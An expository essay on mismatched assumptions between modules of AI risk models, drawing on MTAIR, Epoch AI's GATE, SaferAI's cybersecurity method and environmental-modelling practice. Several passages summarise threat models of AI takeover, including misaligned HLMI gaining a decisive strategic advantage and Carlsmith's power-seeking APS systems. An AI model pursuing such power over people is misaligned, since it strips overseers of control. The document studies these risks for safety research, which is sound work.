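# Inconsistent assumptions between the modules of AI risk models

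## Modular AI risk models and what passes between their parts

A modular AI risk model joins several smaller models to estimate how likely advanced AI is to cause some harm and how large the harm would be. One may forecast when AI of a given ability will arrive, another may estimate how often attackers using it would succeed, and a third may calculate the cost to the economy. Each of these smaller models is a module, which a team builds separately and which takes inputs and returns outputs. An interface is the point where one module's output becomes another's input, and an interface variable is a quantity that crosses it, such as the year in which powerful AI arrives.

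Engineers built risk models from separate parts long before AI risk became a subject of study. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study (1975) broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each event a probability, and combined the probabilities through a logical structure into an estimate for the whole. A reactor, however, has known parts, and its designers can list most of the ways it may fail. AI risk depends on how fast the technology improves, what attackers do with it, how the economy responds and how well institutions hold up, and no single profession studies all of these. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, identifies five research traditions that bear on the problem, from safety engineering to the study of intolerable risk thresholds, and finds none of them sufficient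 alone. Workshop participants also remarked that few people know both a risk domain, such as biological weapons, and how current AI works.

A second reason for dividing the work is that small questions are easier to answer. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that experts lose accuracy when they estimate one broad parameter, because they must keep several factors in mind. Narrow parameters also suit the available evidence, because most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure narrow abilities. But they also warn that experts may make inconsistent assumptions when a question is split. Experts who estimate the overall chance that a hostile state breaks into a network all estimate the same outcome, whatever route they imagine. If the modeller splits the break-in into steps, one expert may be thinking of a stolen password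 and another of an unknown software flaw, and the combined figure may not describe any coherent scenario.

### Four models and their interfaces

The broadest existing model comes from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke et al., 2022), its summary report, maps the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and the relations between them. The team built the map in Analytica, a program for drawing and running decision models. Nodes stand for hypotheses or quantities, and some nodes are modules that contain their own networks. An arrow between two nodes means that information about one changes the estimate for the other, so arrows need not point from cause to effect. For example, the modellers treat a short timeline as evidence that few scientific breakthroughs remain.

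The central event in MTAIR is the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For each year, a hardware module divides the budget an AI project could have by the price of computing and passes on the amount of compute available. A module on AI progress compares this amount with several estimates of what HLMI would require, then returns a date and a kind of machine, such as a descendant of today's deep learning or a software emulation of a human brain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the project's account of the middle of the model, describes the next modules, which estimate whether AI improves itself explosively, whether abilities jump suddenly around HLMI, how fast the economy then grows, and whether HLMI is spread among many projects or concentrated in a few. These modules need the kind of machine as well as the date because a brain emulation that is 99% complete presumably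 has far less than 99% of the abilities of a finished one, which makes a sudden jump more likely. Failure-mode modules then combine these results with others on safety research and return the likelihood of several catastrophic outcomes. When the team first presented the model, it was mainly a structure, and they were still planning how to collect the expert probabilities to fill it.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers much less ground and specifies it more fully. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built GATE to simulate the economic effects of automation. It contains no estimate of harm, so a risk modeller would use it for the economic side of a larger model. Three modules form a loop:

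- The AI development module converts investment, in dollars, into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
- The AI automation module converts the effective compute used to train and to run AI systems into the share of work tasks that AI can perform and the amount of labour it supplies on each of them.
- The macroeconomic module converts automation into output, consumption and new investment, part of which returns to AI development.

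MTAIR has no such loop because its network has no cycles. The MTAIR team notes that its model therefore omits the effect of early AI on GDP, although GDP helps to set the model's AI budgets. Epoch AI closes the loop with a hypothetical planner who chooses saving and investment to maximise the present value of consumption.

Epoch AI calls GATE's modules autonomous and says that others can easily embed the AI development module in models with different views of the economy. The standard version of GATE gives the planner perfect foresight, leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI, and assumes either that displaced workers all move smoothly to other tasks or that they all leave the labour force for good. An automation path taken from GATE holds under those conditions, but the path itself does not include them. Effective compute also reduces all progress in algorithms to a single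 dimension. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation because an improvement may help more at one scale of computing than at another.

Murray and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, start from the other end, with a particular way of doing harm. Their method has six steps. The modeller selects scenarios, breaks each into parameters, estimates the risk without AI, selects indicators of AI ability, asks experts how each ability level would change each parameter, and combines the answers by simulation. In cybersecurity, the established lists of attackers, targets and attack types yield 560 combinations, which the authors cut down by historical frequency and plausibility. For each scenario that survives, the model has four factors:

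annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The probability of success depends jointly on several steps, and most current models of this type treat the parameters as independent.

The interface between the benchmark and the attack deserves the most attention. Experts are told the hardest task that an AI model can solve, and then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a given type of malware. The question is repeated for about five levels of difficulty, and values in between are interpolated. The hardest task a model can solve is defined as one where it succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and on easier ones, and mostly fails on harder ones. This definition is unusually careful, but an evaluator might still count a task as solved after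 one success in ten tries, and applying the experts' curve to that score would overestimate the risk. Even when the score is measured correctly, the estimates depend on interpretation, because experts are asked to infer the broader abilities that such a model would have.

A Bayesian network is a more flexible way to join such parts. It is a diagram of variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to decide when an AI system's contribution to cybercrime becomes intolerable. One example node is the quality of an AI-written attack payload, which could be "expert-level". Benchmarks, red-team exercises, incident data and expert opinion would inform the probability of that state, and a later node, such as the success of an attack,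 would depend on it. Every arrow in the network is an interface. When new evidence arrives, the software updates all the connected probabilities. The paper uses phishing as a case study of how to choose variables, but it offers only a proposal and a research agenda, and there is no finished network to audit.

Murray and colleagues devote much of their paper to the vagueness of current company thresholds, which is itself an interface problem. Company safety frameworks use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" to describe uplift, the help an AI system gives attackers, and most measure it against AI tools already available. Murray and colleagues measure uplift against attackers who use little or no AI. Suppose that unaided attackers succeed in 10% of attempts, attackers with existing tools in 20%, and attackers with a new model in 22%. The new model's uplift is a factor of 1.1 by the companies'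 measure and 2.2 by Murray and colleagues' measure. A modeller who applies the company figure to the unaided rate gets 11%, half the correct value, even though both uplift figures are accurate.

### The chain rule

Where the quantity that crosses an interface is a probability, modellers usually join the parts by the chain rule. In words, the probability that two events both happen equals the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. In symbols:

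P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

A might be "HLMI arrives by 2040" and B "a catastrophe follows". A forecaster supplies P(A), a safety researcher supplies P(B | A), and the product is the probability of an AI catastrophe along that path. The rule extends to longer chains. Murray and colleagues quote a version from Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted engineering risk assessment to AI, in which the probability of a harmful scenario is the probability that a capability exists, times the probability of misuse given that it exists, times the probability of harm given misuse. The last factor can be conditional on misuse alone because nobody can misuse a capability that does not exist, but this holds only if all three factors concern the same capability.

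The rule is exact, with no approximation in it, and it depends on A being one event. Suppose the forecaster has in mind a weaker event A₁ and the safety researcher a stronger event A₂. The model then computes

P(A₁) × P(B | A₂),

which in general is the probability of nothing. It equals the probability of A₁ and B only if the two kinds of AI happen to be equally dangerous, and the probability of A₂ and B only if they happen to be equally likely. Let A₁ be AI that can do most office work, with a probability of 60%, and let A₂ be AI that can do all work, with a probability of 30%, so that A₂ never occurs without A₁. If the chance of catastrophe given A₂ is 20%, the model reports 12%. The correct figure for A₂ is 6%. The correct figure for A₁ depends on the danger from AI that reaches the lower level and stops there, which neither specialist has estimated. If that danger is 2%, the answer is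 6.6%. To justify 12%, the lesser AI would have to be as dangerous as the greater.

MTAIR is a good place to check whether A stays the same, because one team designed the whole chain. The project defines HLMI as machines that can, individually or collectively, perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or quickly learn to do so. The team preferred this term to "transformative AI" and "artificial general intelligence" because it thought those terms carried contested assumptions. In the failure-mode part, "misaligned HLMI" requires that HLMI arises, that nobody aligned it beforehand, and that nobody can correct its course afterwards. Analytica lets a modeller place a linked copy of a node inside another module, so the same estimate can appear at both ends of the chain. In this basic sense, A stays the same.

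The meaning of HLMI changes between parts of the model. Under the arrival definition, a thousand specialised programs that together cover nearly all tasks count as HLMI. The failure-mode part often describes HLMIs as individuals, where one HLMI or a coalition of several gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition. A thousand narrow programs might meet the arrival definition without including anything able to gain such an advantage. The modules on coalitions and on whether HLMI is distributed reduce this difference but do not remove it, and a reader who treats the probability that HLMI arrives as the probability that such an actor exists will overestimate the latter.

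The parts of a model can also describe different times. One route to decisive advantage in MTAIR is for the leading project to outgrow the rest of the world until it accounts for more than half of world GDP. The calculation takes the project's size on the cusp of HLMI from the arrival part and its growth rate from the takeoff part, where the rate applies once HLMI "has matured as a technology". The team acknowledges that using this rate is a naive assumption. A project that begins with 1% of the world economy needs between six and seven doublings to pass one half, if the rest of the economy does not grow. If its output doubles every month, as it might once the technology is mature, this takes about seven months. If output doubles only every six months while the technology is young, it takes more than three years. If the project has a one-year lead over its rivals, the first rate implies a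 takeover and the second does not.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A mismatch occurs when the same interface variable has different meanings, dates or background conditions in two modules. In a mismatch of definition, the modules differ on what the event or quantity is. For example, AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, also uses the abbreviation HLMI, but for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so its survey dates would not fit MTAIR's later modules without adjustment. In a mismatch of date, the modules differ on when a quantity applies or over what period. A forecaster might give the probability that powerful AI arrives by 2040, for example, and the harm module might use it as a probability per year. In a mismatch of world state, the modules differ on background conditions such as safeguards, regulation, defenders and economic growth.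 For example, AI budgets might grow with GDP at its ordinary pace in a hardware module, while automation drives GDP sharply upward in the economic module.

The three overlap. The uplift example above can be classed as a disagreement about a definition (what "uplift" means) or about the world (what tools attackers already have). Finding the disagreement matters more than labelling it. To help find such disagreements, environmental modellers, who have linked separately built models for much longer than AI risk modellers, recommend keeping written records of what each variable means.

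Software will not detect inconsistent assumptions unaided, because the programs that join modules operate on numbers. A program can reject text where it expects a figure, or a date outside the permitted range. If modellers have declared units, it may also reject an attempt to add dollars to computing operations. In a Bayesian network, the probabilities of a node's states must sum to one, but a node labelled "expert-level" can meet this condition whether its author meant a competent professional or the best hacker alive. The chain rule does not expose the error either. Any two probabilities multiply to a number between zero and one, so the 12% in the example looks as plausible as the correct 6%.

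Human reviewers are better placed, but they usually receive one module at a time, which limits what they can catch. Murray and colleagues tested one of their cybersecurity reviewers by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the accompanying reasons, and he objected to all three. The test involved only one expert, but it shows that someone who knows the field can recognise a wrong value. When two modules make inconsistent assumptions, each value may be right for the question its author had in mind, so a reviewer who sees only one of the modules would have nothing to object to.

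## Recording what each module assumes: methods from environmental modelling

A reviewer can object to a mismatch between modules only if someone has written down what each module takes the shared variable to mean. The first task in assembling a modular model is therefore to complete an interface record for every variable that passes between modules. The record gives the variable's meaning, units and dates, and the conditions under which its author estimated it.

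For decades, environmental scientists have needed a way to record what each of their models assumes. A question about a polluted river may require one model of rainfall and soil, another of water flow, and others of fish stocks or farm incomes, often from different laboratories. *Integrated Environmental Modeling* (Laniak, Olchin and colleagues, 2013) combines the results of five workshops on joining such models. By then the earliest integrated models were more than thirty years old, but the field still had no general guidelines for making sure that terms mean the same thing in all the linked models. Each development team made its own decisions, sometimes without stating them.

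### Passing data and passing meaning

Most of the obvious obstacles to joining two models are technical, such as different programming languages, compilers or file formats. Laniak and colleagues report that developers of modelling frameworks, the programs that connect models, have found that every model needs the same few functions. It must start, advance by a time step, accept and supply data on request, and shut down. Two modules that can do this have technical interoperability, meaning that data pass between them.

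Semantic interoperability is the ability to exchange data with the same meaning on both sides. Suppose a soil model calculates how much nitrogen washes into a lake, and a second model uses that figure to predict the growth of algae. The figure includes nitrogen bound up in soil particles, but the algae model is designed for only the dissolved nitrogen that algae can absorb. Both models use milligrams per litre, so a check on units finds no error, and the second model predicts too much algae.

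Rizzoli, Donatelli and colleagues argue in *Semantic links in integrated modelling frameworks* that most problems in linking models come from interfaces that convey too little of this meaning, even when the software is well designed. They say a compiled model is reusable by default as software, but using it soundly as a model is much harder, because its documentation is usually poor, its interface is vague, and its author rarely planned for anyone else to use it. A small group of modellers can still link their work consistently, but large communities of developers easily produce incoherent results. The paper presents this as common experience and does not count cases, but the reasoning applies strongly to AI risk, where the forecaster, the security researcher and the economist may never have met.

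### Integronsters and integral models

Voinov (2010), in *Integronsters and the special role of data*, coined the term "integronsters" for assemblies that are valid as software but useless as models. He argued that they arise when people who join models treat them only as software components. Modellers keep revising their models and recalibrating them to match measurements. Once the models are linked, revising one changes the results of every module downstream. This defeats much of the purpose of dividing the work, which was to let each team develop its own module independently.

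Voinov, Belete and Filatova's slides on joining climate and economic models, *Exploring low-carbon transitions by means of model integration*, list the difficulties for programmers and modellers separately. Programmers have to deal with different languages, different spatial grids and a separate clock in each model. Modellers have to deal with parts that different teams built at different times for different purposes, and that may rest on incompatible assumptions. A framework can solve all the programmers' difficulties without solving any of the modellers'.

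Voinov's remedy is to put measured data between the modules. Suppose a river carried 100 tonnes of nitrogen last year, and a watershed model calculates 120 tonnes for that year and 90 tonnes under a proposed farming rule. The next model in the chain, which covers the bay, was calibrated to the measured 100 tonnes. If it receives the 90 directly, the rule appears to remove 10 tonnes. Under Voinov's method, the watershed model passes on only the change, a reduction of 30 tonnes, and the bay model works with 70. He discusses the problem and the remedy using the linked models of the Chesapeake Bay Program in the United States. A cybercrime module could borrow the method because records of past attacks supply a baseline. Transformative AI has no past arrivals to measure, so the meaning of an arrival year depends entirely on what the forecaster writes down.

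The other response is to avoid joining separate parts. Voinov and Shugart (2013), in *'Integronsters', integral and integrated modeling*, distinguish integrated modelling, which joins existing models, from integral modelling, which builds one model from one conception of the system. Voinov, Perez and colleagues (2020) describe the integral approach as starting with the real system, its dynamics and the available data. In the slides, an integral model comes from one team with one modelling paradigm. The team cares more about the behaviour of the whole than about the detail of each part, and it brings the bias of its own discipline. Voinov, Belete and Filatova conclude that integral models may often be more appropriate.

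GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, is close to an integral model, since one institute built all three modules around one economic theory. But a single team can still use a term inconsistently, as the shifting sense of HLMI in MTAIR shows. An integral model also requires authors who understand every subject it covers, and such people are rare in AI risk. Merging modules is one possible repair, but most assemblers will have to use modules that others built, so they need records of what those modules assume.

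### How much agreement an interface needs

Military modellers met the same difficulty when they linked simulators of tanks, aircraft and sensors. *The Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model* (Tolk and Muguira, 2003) ranks the agreement between two simulations on five levels, from isolated systems to a shared account of the world. A later version, which Tolk, Diallo and Turnitsa apply to large engineering systems in *Applying the Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model*, has six levels above level zero. Laniak and colleagues recommend it to environmental modellers. The table applies it to a timeline that a forecaster supplies to a harm module.

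| Level | What the two sides share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Bits and bytes | The harm module receives the forecaster's file |
| 2. Syntactic | Format of the data | Both sides read the file as a list of years and probabilities |
| 3. Semantic | Meaning of the data | Both authors take arrival to be the same event |
| 4. Pragmatic | Use of the data | The forecaster knows that the harm module uses the year to work out how long defenders have to prepare |
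| 5. Dynamic | Effect of the data | Both authors know how the harm estimate changes if the year moves |
| 6. Conceptual | Assumptions and constraints | Both authors work from one documented account of the world, including what each module leaves out |

The highest level is the least intuitive, and Tolk and Muguira explain it with the example of a future tank. One model calculates the chance that a hit destroys the tank, and another calculates how easily sensors detect it from its infrared signature. Both models use the same terms with the same definitions. Engineers then design new armour that is harder to penetrate and also changes the infrared signature. No code connects the two effects, so if a programmer updates only the first model, the simulated tank becomes tougher but stays as visible as before. The connection appears only in a conceptual model, a written description of which parts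 of the world a model includes and which it omits.

AI risk models can have a similar problem. A rule that delays powerful AI by three years also gives defenders three more years to prepare. If the modeller enters the delay in the timeline module but leaves the defences unchanged in the harm module, the combined model understates the rule's benefit, even though both modules define powerful AI the same way.

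Tolk and Muguira argue that models need only agree on meaning when one simply supplies data to the next and their processes do not interact. Training exercises need more agreement, because two simulators can exchange identical messages and still process them differently, which gives one side an unfair advantage. Simulations used to compare possible solutions need the highest level, agreement on the full conceptual model. By this rule, a modeller who wants one estimate of the probability of catastrophe under present policies needs less agreement than one who wants to rank policies. Even the single estimate requires a statement of background conditions, since the chain rule multiplies probabilities correctly only when they refer to the same world. Tolk and Muguira's rule rests on examples such as the tank, and they describe the tools for checking agreement at the highest level as "limited".

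### Vocabularies and ontologies

The simplest way to define variables consistently is a controlled vocabulary, a list of permitted names with one definition each. Laniak and colleagues give two examples, the Climate and Forecast convention for climate data files and a vocabulary for water data maintained by a consortium of American universities. Scientists who follow the same list can match variables from different sources by name. FRAMES, an American system for environmental assessment, has data dictionaries that work on the same principle. Each dictionary lists the variables that one type of model, such as a watershed model, takes as input or produces, so that users can choose the models for each application. Laniak and colleagues judge that the dictionaries improve consistency between models but do not ensure it.

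Part of the reason lies in the kinds of conflict that a common vocabulary can remove. Tolk and Muguira, borrowing a scheme from work on merging databases, list four:

- Descriptive conflicts, where one name covers two concepts or two names cover one.
- Heterogeneous conflicts, where the authors describe their concepts by different methods.
- Structural conflicts, where the authors arrange the same concept differently.
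- Semantic conflicts, where two concepts only overlap, or one is a subset of the other.

A shared reference vocabulary resolves the first three kinds of conflict, provided that the methods of description are equally expressive, but it only partly resolves semantic conflicts. MTAIR and the AI Impacts surveys define HLMI differently, which is a descriptive conflict that two separate names would resolve. Separate names would not, however, convert a date for AI that does most office work into a date for AI that does all work. For semantic conflicts like this one, Tolk and Muguira recommend a more detailed reference vocabulary and an explicit rule for combining the details. A forecaster could, for example, give a date for each occupation, and each module would calculate the date it needs from those.

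An ontology adds relations between concepts, written in a formal language that a program can process. Rizzoli and colleagues describe one for Seamless, a project that linked models of agriculture and the environment. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The modellers define general concepts, such as quantities, units, space and time.
2. They add the concepts of their subject, which in this case are the actors, actions, conditions and environment of farming.
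3. They describe each model's inputs, outputs, states and parameters in these terms, and attach a unit, a permitted range and a default value to each variable.
4. A reasoner, which is a program that draws logical conclusions from the descriptions, searches the interfaces for conflicts.
5. Other software generates code templates from the descriptions, so that the same interface works in several frameworks.

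People can share and correct the descriptions without opening the model, because they are kept separate from the code. Laniak and colleagues rate this approach above the dictionaries, and state that any component that follows the Seamless definitions can be used in the project's workflows with its meaning assured.

An AI risk team could declare that "AI able to do all work" is a special case of "AI able to do most office work", and that the harm module requires the special case. If someone connected a timeline for the broader class, a program could report that the timeline includes cases that the harm module excludes. This is the error behind the 12% figure in the chain-rule example. But the program can compare only what the authors have declared, so it would miss a disagreement about whether "all work" includes physical work if neither author had considered the question.

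### How many assumptions people miss

How useful a record is depends on how well people can list their own assumptions. Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan (2005), in *A Case Study of Model Context for Simulation Composability and Reusability*, tested this on a model simple enough for a school physics course. The model uses gravity, buoyancy and drag to calculate the position and velocity of a perfectly smooth sphere as it falls through a fluid to the ground. Nine students and faculty members at the University of Virginia received a written description of the model and had two weeks to list every situation in which someone might reuse it and get a wrong answer. The organisers told them to ignore programming choices, such as the method of numerical integration, and offered a small prize for the longest list.

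The organisers then combined the entries, discussed them with the contestants and others, and removed duplicates. The master list contained 29 constraints, each a condition that must hold for the model to be valid. The best three contestants had found 21, 19 and 16 of them, so the winner missed more than a quarter. Nineteen of the constraints concern fixed properties of the sphere, the fluid or the Earth, such as the sphere keeping its mass or the fluid being still. Three concern speed, which changes during the fall. The other seven concern relations between objects, such as the sphere not dissolving in the fluid.

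Some of the constraints rarely matter, such as the requirement that the sphere is light enough to have a negligible effect on the curvature of space-time. Spiegel and colleagues defend including them because users differ, and the engineers who program GPS satellites cannot ignore relativity. In one of their more ordinary examples, a golf ball breaks only the smoothness requirement, but its dimples make the flow around it turbulent at about a tenth of the usual Reynolds number (a measure that combines speed, size and viscosity), so the modeller needs a new drag function. In another, a cannon ball fired at 800 metres per second breaks several constraints, and the modeller must add a second dimension, let the air thin with height, and allow for supersonic drag.

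The study was a friendly contest with nine entrants, so the exact proportions mean little. The master list contains only the assumptions that someone in the group noticed, and the paper does not claim that it is complete, so the winner's true share was at most 21 out of 29. The contestants also knew that they were looking for hidden assumptions, whereas a modeller documenting finished work may not be looking for them. Their task was harder than completing an interface record in one respect, because they had to imagine every possible reuse, whereas the author of a record can ask about one existing module.

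According to the paper, the organisers had noticed before the contest that a group tended to leave out assumptions its own members shared, while another group would list them. Two forecasters who check each other's records may therefore miss the same things, and a reviewer from the harm module's side is more useful. The paper also notes that when modellers leave an interaction between two objects unspecified, software normally treats it as having no effect. This can be a serious error in an assembled model, because joining the parts may create interactions that no author had reason to consider. A record should therefore distinguish between an influence the author judged to be zero and one the author never considered.

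### A completed record

The table below is an invented record for "year transformative AI arrives". Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. That definition is too loose for a calculation, so the forecasters have chosen a test based on economic growth. Other tests are possible, and the record is meant to show which one they chose.

| Field | Entry |
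|---|---|
| Event | The first calendar year in which world output, after inflation, is at least 20% higher than in the year before, and AI does most of the additional work |
| Who observes it | The World Bank, from its figures for world output; three economists, named in advance, decide whether AI did most of the additional work |
| Unit | Calendar year, as the probability of arrival by 31 December: 10% by 2032, 50% by 2045, 80% by 2100. The remaining 20% means no arrival by 2100 |
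| As-of date | 1 October 2026 |
| Conditions | Assumed: no government halts the largest AI training runs. Averaged over: fast and slow growth in spending on AI. Not considered: shortages of electricity |
| Source | Median of twelve forecasters, with the question exactly as they read it |
| Excluded cases | Recovery from a war or depression; AI that could do the work but that firms have not adopted; a catastrophe that stops growth before it reaches 20% |

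The first two fields belong together because readers can each interpret an event in their own way if nobody can observe it. Naming the observer also reveals delays. The World Bank calculates a year's output after the year has ended, so a module in which governments respond to arrival should not let them respond in the same year. The unit field keeps readers from mistaking "2045" for the forecasters' expected date. The forecasters gave a one-in-five chance that the event does not happen this century, and an average date has no clear value if the event may never happen. The as-of date shows what the forecasters could have known and lets an auditor track later changes in their assumptions.

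The conditions field needs the most care because forecasters can treat a condition in two ways. They may assume that it holds, or they may average over the possibility that it does not. Suppose that arrival by 2045 has a probability of 50% if no government halts training and 10% if one does, and that a halt has a probability of 25%. The average is

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%.

Both 50% and 40% are correct answers to different questions. A later module might multiply one of them by the 75% chance of no halt to find the probability of arrival without a halt. Using the 50% gives the correct 37.5%, but using the 40% counts the chance of a halt twice and gives 30%. The table records that the forecasters assumed no halt, so multiplying their figure is legitimate.

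The harm module's author should complete the same fields for the input that the module needs, without first seeing the forecasters' version. If the module estimates deaths from attacks on power grids, its author might write that arrival means AI able to plan and carry out such an attack without expert help, and that testers at an AI company observe it, perhaps before release. The two records plainly differ under "event", but the excluded cases reveal less obvious differences. Attackers do not have to wait for firms to adopt AI, so the dangerous ability could exist in 2035 while world output does not jump until 2045. Each record is accurate on its own, but a model that multiplies the forecasters' probability of arrival by the probability of harm after arrival would omit all the harm in those ten years. The forecasters also exclude a catastrophe that stops growth before it reaches 20%, although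 an early catastrophe is one of the outcomes that the harm module is supposed to estimate.

After this comparison, each author should read the other's record and add any assumption that seems to be missing. The falling-body contest suggests that they will find some. It is also a reason to name the source in full, including the exact question and the method of combining answers, so that a later reader can look for assumptions that both authors overlooked.

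### Whether a short record is enough

Ontologies take a lot of work, because specialists have to agree on the concepts, write them in a formal language and keep them current. For models that cross disciplines, even the extent of the task is unclear, and Voinov, Belete and Filatova ask whether such an ontology would have to cover every concept in every discipline involved. Shared tools of this kind may also spread slowly. Rizzoli and colleagues wrote in 2005 that groups other than the original developers rarely adopt a modelling framework. In 2013 Laniak and colleagues listed eighteen frameworks as a sample and remarked that no two had independently arrived at the same standard for joining models. These observations are indirect evidence about ontologies, because frameworks are larger than the ontologies some of them contain. Neither paper measures how much work an ontology takes or how many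 errors it prevents.

An appendix to the National Research Council's *Defense Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* (2006) warns that a project whose parts fit together within a narrow domain may appear to have solved the general problem. Higher-level managers may then see no need to invest in better methods. A set of AI risk modules that share one institute's ontology could create the same impression, because every automated check would pass until someone added a module from elsewhere.

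The argument for a short record is that few variables pass between the modules of current AI risk models. Murray and colleagues' cybersecurity formula has four factors, and a chain from arrival to harm may pass on only a date and a kind of AI. A team could write records for all of these in a few days, without special software. Nobody appears to have tested how many mismatches such a record would reveal in an AI risk model, so the claim that it captures most of the benefit is a judgement. The falling-body study gives that claim some support, since a single careful reader found 21 of 29 constraints without any form to fill in. But the model in that study was far simpler than a forecast of AI and still had at least 29 constraints, and seven fields cannot hold everything of that kind. The short record works best if the people filling it in concentrate on conditions that the neighbouring module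 might treat differently.

Common definitions become more useful as the number of modules grows. If ten teams define transformative AI differently and any of their modules may be joined to any other, an assembler may have to compare 45 pairs of definitions. If each team relates its definition to one common reference, ten comparisons are enough. Evidence from software engineering also favours common rules when developers adopt them early. Spiegel and colleagues cite a project by Sullivan and Knight, who assembled a fault-analysis tool from several million lines of existing code in about one person-week, writing only about 10,000 lines themselves. They said this was easy because the components had been designed to be joined. Most AI risk modules were not designed this way, and their assemblers will start with a few records written after the fact. An institute that publishes a module for others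 to embed, as Epoch AI does with the AI development part of GATE, has more reason to write formal definitions, because it cannot know in advance which modules its own will have to fit.

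## Checking that modules mean the same event by transformative AI

An auditor comparing two interface records for the same variable should start with the event fields, because the dates and conditions mean little unless both records refer to the same event. Researchers have defined powerful AI in many ways, and some definitions differ only in a word such as "most" or "every". Even careful writers sometimes attach a date for one definition to the name of another.

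### What arrival forecasters predict

The best-known dates come from the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The surveys' version of HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. For both, the organisers told respondents to leave out work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

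In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that brings about changes at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model developed the idea, need something they can measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review by the research organisation RAND, gives the usual tests as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. If the world economy now grows by 3% a year, the growth test means about 30%. AI could pass the labour test while growth stays near 3%, for example if electricity shortages or slow regulators hold back the rest of the economy. Two modules that both cite Karnofsky may therefore still use different events.

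The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, uses a much narrower milestone called the automated coder. This is an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI project. Forecasters care about this milestone because it could speed up AI research, but an automated coder might be unable to run a laboratory or persuade voters.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict the dates of two events, each of which requires a public announcement and a single system that passes four tests. For "weakly general" AI, the tests are a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person), a set of language puzzles, the mathematics section of an American school exam, and an old video game. For the "first general" AI, they are a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, exam questions from many subjects, programming problems, and the assembly of a complicated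 model car from written instructions. Neither set of tests includes an economic measure. Some of the conditions are also quite specific. For example, the system must have seen fewer than ten of the school exams in training, which could disqualify a system that is obviously good enough at mathematics.

### What risk arguments assume

Authors of harm modules have their own targets, which they chose to suit an argument about danger. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns "APS" systems, named after three properties:

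- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what it would gain by holding power over people.

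Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. He put a 65% probability on APS systems becoming feasible and affordable to build by 2070, and 80% on strong incentives to build and deploy them if so. The other four steps run from the difficulty of making such systems safe to an existential catastrophe. The product was about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

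An APS system can have a narrower range of abilities than HLMI, since it may be unable to fold laundry or drive a truck. But it must be able to make plans, which the survey's definition doesn't require and which a collection of narrow programs, like the one that could satisfy MTAIR's arrival definition, might not do. Someone combining the modules might still replace Carlsmith's 65% with the survey's probability of HLMI by 2070, which is also above 50%. The product of the probabilities would hardly change, so the substitution would look harmless, but Carlsmith's later probabilities would then be conditional on an event he had not considered.

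Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for systems that at least match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This level, termed "Exceptional AGI" (artificial general intelligence), is far below HLMI, which surpasses all human workers at every task, including physical ones. The paper leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work. If a modeller joined an HLMI timeline to a risk estimate based on Exceptional AGI, the dangerous system would arrive too late in the model. The estimate would also omit the risks left to future work, some of which HLMI might bring.

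### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. Capability begins when an AI system can first do a given task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms and other users have built that ability into widely used products or ordinary work. Transformation begins when AI has large, measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

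The intervals between the stages can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will necessarily be so slow, since companies can distribute software almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sufficiently capable AI might also help speed up its own adoption. They point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because one is predicting capability and the other transformation.

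The table assigns each target to a stage and compares it with HLMI as the survey defines it.

| Target | Stage | Does it require physical work? | Relation to the survey's HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL | Capability | Yes | Almost the same event |
| TAI | Transformation | Not by definition | Usually later, but could occur without HLMI |
| APS systems | Capability | No | Overlaps, and probably earlier |
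| Automated coder | Capability | No | Earlier |
| Metaculus's weakly general AI | Capability, after a public test | No | Earlier |
| Metaculus's first general AI | Capability, after a public test | Yes, the model car | Probably earlier |
| Exceptional AGI | Capability | No | Earlier, and HLMI would satisfy it |

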